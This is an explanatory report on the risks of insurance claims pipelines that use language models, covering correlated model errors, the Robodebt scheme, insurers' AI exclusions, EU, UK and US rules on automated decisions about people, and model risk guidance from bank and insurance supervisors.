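*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the answers of more than 350 models. It measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. On one set of questions, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of models from the same developer shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

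Suppose the insurer's first model gets 400 claims wrong. If the second model errs independently on 0.4% of claims, it will be wrong on one or two of those 400, and comparing the answers will expose nearly all the errors. Suppose instead that the second model also gets half of the 400 wrong, which is plausible if illegible scans cause many of the errors, and gives the same wrong answer as the first on 60% of those. Then the comparison misses 120 errors. Catching the other 280 is still worthwhile, but an insurer that assumed independence would expect to miss almost none.

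Shared errors also distort tests in which a language model marks the answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. An insurer needs people to label some of the answers to correct for this.

Later work supports this. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this correlation comes from forecasting itself, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, while reading a medical letter involves no such surprise. Running one model repeatedly is also a weak check. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth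 about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group, the ten got 67.6% of answers correct, slightly worse than the 70.2% for one copy alone.

There is some dispute about how to interpret such numbers. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that how much agreement counts as "excess" depends on how independent models are assumed to behave, and on which models and questions are included. If some questions are hard, models will fail on them together even if they have nothing else in common. This matters less to an insurer than to a theory of why models agree, because an error that both models make on a hard claim goes unnoticed whatever the reason.

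In practice, the insurer should measure how many of the first model's errors the second one catches on the insurer's own claims. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise treats a different supplier or architecture as weak evidence of independence and recommends comparing how the models behave.

### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, is the best-documented example of one wrong rule applied to a very large number of people, though it used no language model. Beach (2026) describes the scheme in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment approving the final settlement. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the government took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period and compared the result with the income they had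 reported each fortnight. Anyone whose figures differed had to explain why, and those who did not supply enough information received a debt.

Spreading income evenly over a year gives wrong answers for people with irregular work. Someone who earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight. If that person received benefits in the second half and truthfully reported no income, the calculation would indicate an overpayment.

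The Australian government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The fault was in the rule, which used averaged income to calculate debts. An ordinary software test would not have revealed it, because a program can average income correctly and still produce an unlawful debt. A language model pipeline could fail in the same way if its written instructions misstate the terms of the policy.

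Robodebt also shows that a faulty system can keep running after its faults are detected. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry. Beach adds that a tribunal had repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for debts and that the government had received legal advice that the practice was unlawful. The scheme still ran for almost three more years. The $1.2m figure for a fault found after a week therefore holds only if somebody has the authority to stop the pipeline and uses it.

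Reversing the harm has taken longer than the scheme lasted. The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million in a first settlement. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists a further A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. People who chose an individual assessment can expect payment from mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. Reuters (2025) put total repayment and compensation at A$2.4 billion. That total appears to include about A$1 billion in uncollected debts that the government cancelled, but even without them the government will pay out nearly twice what it collected.

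The money also measures only part of the loss. Beach refers to many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to a Robodebt, and the settlement compensates some relatives for psychiatric illness that followed.

### How liability insurers treat the risk

Companies can buy insurance against some claims over their use of AI, but insurers face the correlation problem on a larger scale because one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of their customers at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from the same mistake by an AI provider, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*.

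*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public materials. It concluded that most of the threats were familiar risks in a new form. The clearest new one was that many companies build their systems on the same few general-purpose models, called foundation models, which breaks the independence that lets insurers pool losses. Scattered errors do still average out, as in the first version of the example. An expert at the reinsurer Munich Re therefore puts it too strongly, as a general statement, in Insurance Business' *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve* by holding that the law of large numbers does not apply to errors in AI output.

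Many insurers have responded by preparing to exclude AI from their policies. By November 2025, AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to do so. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) lists three. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 applies to injury and damage from products and completed work.

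These three forms probably matter little to a claims pipeline, because its errors mostly cause financial loss. Chubb expects systemic harm from automated claims handling to fall mainly under professional indemnity, which covers negligent services. Berkley's exclusion is more relevant because it applies to professional indemnity policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reports that it removes cover for any claim based on the "actual or alleged use" of AI.

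CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. It cites a press report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents, reports in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* that regulators approved just over 41% of filings between January and April and refused under 1%. The two sources probably count different filings, and many in the second count may still have been pending.

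Approval does not mean that an insurer will use the exclusion. AIG has no current plans to apply its own, and Jergler's sources did not expect to know how widely insurers were using the forms until policies came up for renewal. About 40% of the AI exclusions in the Big "I" data were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a customer's ordinary cover runs out. Very large losses reach these policies, so the pattern is consistent with insurers worrying about accumulation.

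Model suppliers rarely take on the loss either. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If the insurer in the example pays $150,000 a year for its model, it could recover less than 1% of the $20.8m.

### Staff errors and payment limits

One objection is that human staff can also all make the same error. If an insurer gives its thirteen adjusters a wrong instruction, they will all make the same wrong decision. People also wrote the Robodebt rule. Replacing a pipeline with staff therefore does not remove common-cause errors.

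Human review probably reduces some worst-case losses. Adjusters misread letters in different ways, and one who sees the same odd result ten times in a day may ask about it. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's, although reading claims is a different kind of task. But noticing a problem is not enough to stop it. According to the Australian Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, public servants were among those who raised concerns about Robodebt, and ministers dismissed or ignored them.

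The staff may also be worse on average. If they get 2% of claims wrong at $2,000 each, their errors cost the insurer $4m a year, while the pipeline's errors average $1m a year, including the occasional bad year. Over a long period the pipeline is the better choice, as long as the insurer can survive the bad year and the people harmed get proper redress. The main reason for review is therefore to shorten the bad year, which does not require a person to approve all 100,000 claims.

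Payment limits only partly contain the loss. A limit of $5,000 per claim would not stop any of the errors in the example, which cost $2,000 each, and in principle 100,000 payments of $5,000 could total $500m. A limit on the total paid each week is better, but it has to be tight. If the pipeline normally pays $4.8m a week, the fault adds about $385,000, or 8%, so a limit set 20% above the normal total would not stop it. Neither kind of limit catches underpayments, wrongful refusals or reserves that are too low.

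### When "catastrophic" is the wrong word

Whether a $20.8m loss is catastrophic depends on the insurer's finances. If the 100,000 claims cost an average of $20,000, the insurer pays $2 billion a year in claims. The loss adds about 1% to that, and the company would survive. The same loss could make a small insurer with $25m of capital insolvent.

In debates about AI, a worst-case loss can also mean something much larger. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, warned investors of a catastrophic incident that could exceed what insurers can cover. A faulty claims pipeline at one company would cause a far smaller loss. Specialists disagree about the danger even to the insurance market as a whole. Analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter argue in Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single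 Point of Failure Rethink* that AI alone does not create the single points of failure that catastrophe models of cyber risk usually address, although they expect it to make cyber losses more frequent and severe.

The worst-case loss for many pipelines is better described as "expensive" or "unfair" than "catastrophic". A model that assigns cause-of-injury codes processes a large volume of records and may make errors that share a cause, but they are easy to reverse because analysts check the codes every quarter and can rerun the model overnight. A loss is catastrophic when it threatens the company's solvency or when the decisions do lasting harm to many people. Robodebt did lasting harm to many people without threatening the Australian government's solvency.

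## Checking what the law requires for decisions about people

The Robodebt debts were unlawful because of how the government calculated them. The law can also forbid a decision because no person took part in it, even if the amount is right. EU and UK data protection law has special rules for automated decisions about people, and some US states have rules of their own. Four questions, asked in order, show whether such rules apply to an output of a pipeline:

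1. Does the output decide something about a person?
2. Does the decision have a legal effect on that person, or a similarly significant one?
3. Did someone take a meaningful part in the decision before it took effect?
4. If nobody did, what must the organization do?

The test ends if the answer to question 1 or 2 is "no", or if the answer to question 3 is "yes". The organization must still follow the rest of data protection law, including the duty to keep personal data accurate.

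### Whether the output decides something about a person

The first three questions come from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), titled *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. Profiling means using someone's data to evaluate or predict things about them, such as their health or reliability.

The GDPR does not define "decision". *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interprets the word broadly. It covers any conclusion that follows analysis of personal information and may influence an action or engage a person's rights. Software that merely applies a rule that a person has set does not make a decision. For example, if a shop chooses which payment cards to accept, a terminal that rejects other cards is only carrying out that choice.

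Sending a claim down the automatic route is probably a decision, or at least part of one, because the route depends on the claim's value, which the model estimates by evaluating the claimant's injury. An insurer might argue that its referral rule works like the card terminal, since a manager decided that every claim above $5,000 goes to an adjuster, but applying that rule still requires the model's estimate.

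An output can also count as a decision when another organization acts on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would escape Article 22, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

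The ruling depends on how the recipient uses the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, notes that the Court relied on the German court's account that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. A score that a lender weighs against other evidence might not count as an automated decision.

In the claims pipeline, an intermediate output can therefore be a decision even if an adjuster signs the letter. If adjusters refuse nearly every claim that the model labels as likely fraud, the label probably determines the outcome. The same applies when an insurer buys fraud scores from a vendor, so the purchase alone does not determine which company has to comply.

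A case reserve used only in the accounts falls outside these rules, because the first question in the test rules it out. The insurer needs to repeat the test if the settlement software caps offers at the reserve, or if adjusters in practice offer the reserve amount. The insurer can prevent both uses by hiding the reserve from the people and programs that negotiate.

### Whether the effect is legal or similarly significant

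A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status. Refusing a valid insurance claim has such an effect, because the policy or the law entitles the claimant to the money. Paying the claim in full also has a legal effect, although the claimant then has little reason to object.

Other effects count if they are about as serious. The ICO's list of factors includes a person's health, access to essential services and finances, with the "provision or denial of insurance or benefits" listed under finances. A one-day delay in a payment would rarely qualify, but a three-month delay could if the claimant cannot work and needs the money for rent.

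The same $300 underpayment may annoy one claimant and leave another without physiotherapy. The ICO advises applying the safeguards to everyone unless the organization can confidently separate the people who face significant effects from those who do not. A claims pipeline rarely has the information to do that, since a medical file contains little about a claimant's savings. The practical approach is to treat every payment, refusal and long delay as significant, but not the codes and ratings that stay in a pricing dataset.

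### Whether a person was meaningfully involved

Article 22 applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. EU data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines, quoted in Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review", so having an employee just click "approve" would not be enough to avoid the article. UK statute now includes this condition in Article 22A of the UK GDPR, the UK's amended version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which treats a decision as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement.

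ICO gives criteria for what is meaningful. The reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where the assessment can affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and other factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision. The ICO says spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. If the insurer pays 60,000 small claims a year automatically and an auditor examines 5% of them before payment, the other 57,000 are still fully automated in law. Sampling may still be an excellent way to find a common-cause error.

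The review must also come before the organization applies the decision, while the reviewer can still change it. A supervisor who watches a screen as payments go out is too late to change most of them, and an auditor who samples last month's claims is too late to change any. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as review either. Of the arrangements described earlier, only having a human in the loop who examines the case keeps a decision from falling under these rules.

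The ICO also recommends keeping a record of how the human reviewer was involved. A record of which documents the adjuster opened, what they changed and why is better evidence than a log of approvals, which shows only that somebody clicked. Keeping this record takes little extra work if the claims software creates it automatically.

Organizations often misjudge how automated their decisions are. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, many employers told the ICO that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions. The ICO's evidence suggested that the tools were often in effect deciding about candidates, without meaningful human involvement. An insurer may have the same problem if each of its adjusters approves 400 claims a day, which leaves just over a minute per claim.

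In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decision-making. The case began with a complaint to the French regulator in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts through automated systems without adequately informing them. The fine would be the second-largest under the GDPR. Uber said it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the notice from the EU's board of data protection authorities, lists breaches of Article 22 and Article 13, which concerns the information that people must receive.

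The ICO's criteria are not final. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026) describes the text of 31 March 2026 as a consultation draft that will inform a statutory code of practice. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, according to the government announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In November, the new body still listed its guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026). Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, that specify which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful. An insurer that meets the draft criteria is in a good position but should check the final text.

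### Whether officials have a duty to inquire

A public official who decides with the help of AI may have to inquire into the AI's recommendation as well as consider it honestly. English courts already require public decision-makers to take reasonable steps to obtain the information they need, a duty that the House of Lords set out in the Tameside case of 1976. The argument is that this duty extends to AI advice, so the official should know which documents the model read, whether any were missing and how often the model is wrong on similar cases. On this view, an official who adopts a fluent summary without asking any of this has not decided on a proper basis, even with full authority to disagree.

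An official's use of a language model can reasonably be compared with reliance on staff advice, and the comparison works best when the official can open the original documents and somebody has tested the model on similar cases. Ministers and senior officials have always relied on summaries by their staff, and courts generally let them judge how much to investigate. Public bodies could not function if every official had to redo the work of every adviser. But an official can ask a colleague what they read and expect an answer based on what the colleague did. A language model's answer to the same question is another output, which may not describe how it reached the first one.

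Courts have not settled how far the duty extends to AI advice, and it binds public bodies rather than private insurers. It is still useful for judging a review process because it concerns what the reviewer knows. Similarly, under the ICO's criteria, reviewers should understand the system's limits and consider the data behind the decision.

### What follows in the European Union

Article 22 reads like a right that someone has to claim. The Court of Justice instead treats it as a prohibition in principle, so a claimant does not have to object for it to apply, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. Rijo reports that the European Commission has tried to change this reading. Under the rule as the Court interprets it, an insurer may not make a significant decision by machine alone unless one of three exceptions applies:

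- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorizes it and protects the person's interests.
- The person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception covers only a contract between the person and an organization that controls the data. The warehouse worker with the injured knee has no contract with the insurer, because the employer bought the policy. A pedestrian hit by an insured driver has no contract with the insurer either. Even for its own customers, an insurer has to show that automation is necessary, which may be hard if it could examine every claim by employing thirteen more people.

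A second restriction applies to injury claims because they rely on medical records. Health data is one of the GDPR's special categories, as are ethnicity and religion. Whichever of the three exceptions the insurer uses, a fully automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law. Without such a law, an EU insurer needs the claimant's explicit consent to pay an injury claim automatically.

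Consent also has to be freely given. A claimant who must choose between automatic payment tomorrow and an adjuster in six months has little real choice, so the insurer has to offer a decision by an adjuster within a reasonable time. The insurer needs adjusters for this, but it can't know in advance how many claimants will choose that option.

If the insurer relies on contract or consent, the claimant can obtain human intervention after the decision, state their view and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include its own safeguards. The exceptions therefore replace human review before the decision with human review on request.

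Claimants can also ask how the insurer reached the decision. The Court of Justice explained this right on 27 February 2025 in its ruling on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), after a mobile phone company had refused a customer based on an automated credit check. According to Rijo, the organization must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If it invokes a trade secret, it must submit the secret to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Three months after the ruling, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to supply information that met this standard.

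The Court added that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation, but telling people how different data would have changed the result may be. This kind of explanation works better for a credit score than for a language model, whose written reasons may not reflect how it produced the answer. An insurer can still store the facts that the model extracted, the page each fact came from and the rule used to calculate the payment. It can also run the claim again with one fact changed. For the knee claim, that might show that the insurer would have paid $1,320 more if the pipeline had counted twelve physiotherapy sessions at $120 instead of one. The claimant could check the number of sessions against the bill.

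### How the AI Act adds to this

The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists them by use, and its insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. That entry does not cover claims handling, so it would not make the injury pipeline high-risk. The pipeline could become part of a high-risk system if the insurer used the extracted medical facts to set a person's health premium. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits, which would include a European version of Robodebt.

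Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the insurer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve each ordinary insurance output before it takes effect. Insurers must also comply with the GDPR, and a decision overseen by a human on the loop could satisfy the AI Act but still breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

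These duties were due on 2 August 2026, and older guides still give that date. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. High-risk systems that are part of regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

Systems already in service get a longer exemption. If an insurer puts a health pricing system into service before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. Relying on this exemption is risky for an insurer because developers often replace language models, and replacing one could well count as a significant design change.

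Like all providers and deployers of AI systems, the injury insurer already has a duty under the act to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use these systems. The 2026 regulation softened this duty, so an employer does not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Chambers, a legal publisher, notes that insurers' AI systems outside the high-risk category remain subject to the governance rules for insurance.

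### What follows in the United Kingdom

Until 5 February 2026, the UK had the same prohibition as the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which do not apply to decisions made before that date. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

An organization may now use most kinds of data to make significant decisions by machine alone if it provides four safeguards under Article 22C. It must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An insurer could settle a claim for a cracked windscreen with no person involved, as long as the customer can reach a person afterwards.

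Injury claims are also different under Article 22B, which restricts any significant automated decision that relies even partly on special category data, such as a single hospital letter. The insurer then has two options. It can obtain explicit consent covering all the personal data it uses for the decision. Or it can show a substantial public interest and also that the decision is either necessary for a contract with the person or required or authorized by law. UK law recognizes a substantial public interest in some insurance purposes, which may help with an insurer's own policyholders. It does not help much with the warehouse worker, who has no contract with the insurer, unless a law requires or authorizes the decision.

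The 2026 reform therefore changed less for injury insurers than its general description suggests. It would be a mistake for them to stop human review of medical claims after reading that the UK now permits automated decisions.

An insurer would not avoid the restriction by removing the medical documents before the final step. If an earlier model reads the hospital letter and passes only a severity grade to the payment step, the decision still relies on health data, because the grade comes from the letter and describes the claimant's health.

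### What follows in the United States

The US has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and the duties depend on the state and the type of decision. The strictest rules concern health coverage. Several states, including California, require a qualified clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. Software may help the clinician but may not issue the refusal. These laws require human review before a refusal, where an error harms the patient most, but generally let insurers approve treatment automatically.

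The laws differ in which insurers they cover and who counts as a qualified clinician. A national insurer needs to check each state's statute. An insurer that handles injury claims should find out whether a similar rule applies when it refuses to authorize treatment, such as further physiotherapy.

California also has broader privacy rules on automated decision-making technology. According to Rijo, the state's privacy regulator finalized them in July 2025, the Office of Administrative Law approved them that September, and the duties apply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved only if they can interpret the output, actually analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the ICO's, although the ICO's guidance puts more weight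 on training.

The consequences are milder than in Europe. A business must notify people before it uses the technology, explain the decision if they ask, and generally let them opt out. It can often skip the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The rules apply to decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare services, and the final list does not include insurance. The rules therefore probably wouldn't cover the injury insurer's payments, but they would cover its use of a model to screen job applicants.

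### When a person has to look

The injury insurer can now sort its outputs by when the law requires a person to be involved. The table applies to outputs that nobody has meaningfully examined yet. It covers only the rules on automated decisions, so other insurance law may still require a review.

| Output | When these rules require a person |
|---|---|
| Case reserve used only in the accounts, EU or UK | Never |
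| Injury payment or refusal based on medical records, EU or UK, with no consent or other legal ground | Before the decision takes effect |
| The same decision with valid explicit consent | Afterwards, if the claimant asks |
| Windscreen claim with no health data, UK | Afterwards, if the customer asks |
| The same windscreen claim, EU | Before, unless an exception applies |
| Refusal of treatment as medically unnecessary by a California health insurer | Before the refusal |
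| Injury payment under California's rules on automated decision-making technology | Probably never |

The first row contains the largest sums. But the $80m reserve shortfall in the earlier example would not involve any decisions about people, so data protection law would not require anyone to review those reserves.

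## Checking the rules for models and for the professionals who sign

The $80m reserve shortfall falls outside data protection law but under two other sets of duties. Even when no individual is affected, supervisors expect banks and insurers to control model risk, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or used for the wrong purpose. Professional standards hold actuaries responsible for the figures they sign, including those that began as a language model's output.

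These duties also differ from data protection law in what counts as review. Under the ICO's draft guidance, examining 5% of payments leaves the other 95% fully automated. For model risk, a well-chosen 5% sample may be good evidence that the reserves are sound as a whole, and nobody has to approve each reserve.

### What US regulators asked of banks in 2011

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk. Bankers call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve reference number. The guidance is for banks, but its main ideas suit any organization that relies on a model.

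One of those ideas is effective challenge, meaning critical review by people who can get a model changed. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the old and new guidance, the regulators said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. At the injury insurer, a reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the pipeline by June has little incentive to find faults. An engineer who has never set a reserve may lack the competence, and a junior analyst whose report goes only to the project manager lacks influence.

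The 2011 guidance also divided validation into three parts. Conceptual soundness concerns whether the method suits its purpose, for example whether a language model should estimate claim costs at all. Outcomes analysis compares the model's results with what happened, and ongoing monitoring continues such checks after launch. Outcomes analysis is slow for injury claims because the insurer may not know a claim's final cost for years. Until then, the insurer has to rely on people to compare a sample of reserves with the claim files.

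The regulators went into detail on the separation of reporting lines between developers and validators, validators' pay, the checking of computer code, and override analysis, which examines how often staff change a model's output and why. An insurer can do override analysis cheaply. If adjusters change none of the reserves they review in a month, either the model is very good or the adjusters are not examining the files.

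### What replaced it in 2026

On 17 April 2026, the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) withdrew SR 11-7 and issued shorter guidance. The Federal Reserve published it as SR 26-2, and the OCC published it as the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". They also narrowed the definition of a model to a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, so simple arithmetic and fixed rules no longer count as models.

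Suppose a bank's lending pipeline has three steps. A language model reads an applicant's payslips and extracts the income, a statistical model estimates the chance of default, and a fixed rule rejects anyone whose estimated chance is above 5%. The guidance covers only the statistical model. If the language model reads a monthly wage as a weekly one, the estimate of default will be wrong even though the statistical model works correctly.

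The exclusion may matter less in this example because, as Orrick explains, the regulators treat data quality as part of a model's inherent risk. A bank that assesses its default model properly should therefore ask where the income figures come from. But the guidance would not cover a pipeline with no statistical model, in which a language model reads a document and a fixed rule sets the payment. Orrick advises banks to control such systems through their general risk management.

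The guidance isn't enforceable either. The regulators wrote that they will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it, though they can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor control of models. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the 2011 threshold was $1 billion.

The regulators loosened the rules because banks, especially small ones, had been applying the 2011 guidance more rigidly than intended, with fixed validation cycles and layers of documentation. The new guidance lets a bank give light oversight to a model with low inherent risk and little effect on the bank's business. This is sensible for a spreadsheet that forecasts demand for office supplies.

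The regulators also now put less weight on whether validation is independent and more on how rigorous it is. A careful review by a close colleague can be better than a superficial one by a separate department. But people who build an extraction step tend to test it on the kinds of documents they had in mind while building it, so having somebody else choose the test files is still worthwhile for a pipeline that handles 100,000 claims a year.

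In April the agencies also promised to ask the public soon for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consultancy CRA, still described this request as planned. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026.

### What bank examiners may ask

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin that introduces a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for artificial intelligence, following an executive order that autumn, and the framework covers ordinary systems. It is mainly relevant to generative and agentic systems, because April's guidance still applies to other kinds of AI (OCC, 2026).

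Examiners can use the OCC's framework to decide what to ask, but banks do not have to follow it. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC also told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, so a wrong loan decision caused by a language model is still a credit or compliance problem.

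The framework's main principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. The OCC bases risk more on what a system can do than on its technical sophistication. For example, it says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents. By the same reasoning, an insurer should worry more about a small, cheap model that pays claims than about a leading model that drafts letters for adjusters to edit.

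The framework includes both kinds of oversight described earlier, human in the loop and human on the loop. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that a human on the loop needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. A supervisor who can stop the pipeline but cannot see what it is paying would not meet that requirement.

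Morrison Foerster adds that the level of human involvement may depend on a system's consequences, autonomy, reversibility and operating volume. Higher volume can be a reason for either more or less human review. A fault does more damage in a pipeline with 100,000 claims than in one with 1,000, but having a person approve every claim also costs a hundred times as much. The summary also mentions monitoring for rare events that could cause material harm, as well as for average performance. Monitoring only the average would not distinguish between two pipelines that have the same average error rate but very different worst years.

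The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and stated that a human had "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content. By that account, a human was in the loop, but the statement doesn't indicate how thorough the review was. A bank that describes the review of its loan decisions in similar terms should expect its examiner to ask for more detail.

Other US bank supervisors are moving in the same direction. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September an umbrella group for the state agencies that supervise about 79% of US banks published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. None of this requires a person to review each output. But a bank that can't answer an examiner's questions about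 its pipeline is in a weak position, even if the questions don't come from a binding document.

Models that a bank buys can be hard to validate because the supplier may refuse to reveal how they work. April's guidance applies the principles of model risk management to these models even when the bank cannot validate them fully. US agencies have also proposed new guidance on risks from suppliers, and in November they gave the public more time to comment (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

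CRA says countries' approaches to model and AI risk are increasingly divergent. A firm outside the US should therefore start with its own supervisor's document, such as Guideline E-23 in Canada or supervisory statement SS1/23 for UK banks.

### What European supervisors expect of insurers

The injury pipeline is outside the AI Act's high-risk category, so the act's heavier duties do not apply. EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) is meant for systems outside that category. It explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI. The Opinion does not create new duties for insurers, but the laws it interprets are binding. They include Solvency II, which covers insurers' capital and governance, and DORA, which covers the resilience of their computer systems.

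The Actuarial Association of Europe's *AAE Note on EIOPA's Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) lists six areas of control:

- fairness and ethics
- data governance
- documentation and record-keeping
- transparency and explainability
- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

An insurer cannot substitute human oversight for the other five. An adjuster reviewing a reserve needs a record of which documents the model read, and that record is useless if the scans were illegible.

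Under the Opinion, the insurer's board, or the equivalent body, is responsible. The compliance, audit and actuarial functions and the data protection officer also have roles, and an insurer may appoint an AI officer or committee. An insurer remains responsible for a system it buys. EIOPA suggests that insurers investigate suppliers, put suitable terms in contracts and add controls of their own where trade secrets prevent a full explanation.

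The actuarial function's role matters most for the $80m shortfall. Under Solvency II, this function coordinates the calculation of technical provisions, the amount an insurer must hold to meet its future obligations to policyholders, and case reserves feed into that calculation. The Opinion refers to the actuarial function's oversight of AI systems within its remit, so the actuaries cannot leave oversight of the claims department's pipeline entirely to others if their own figures depend on it.

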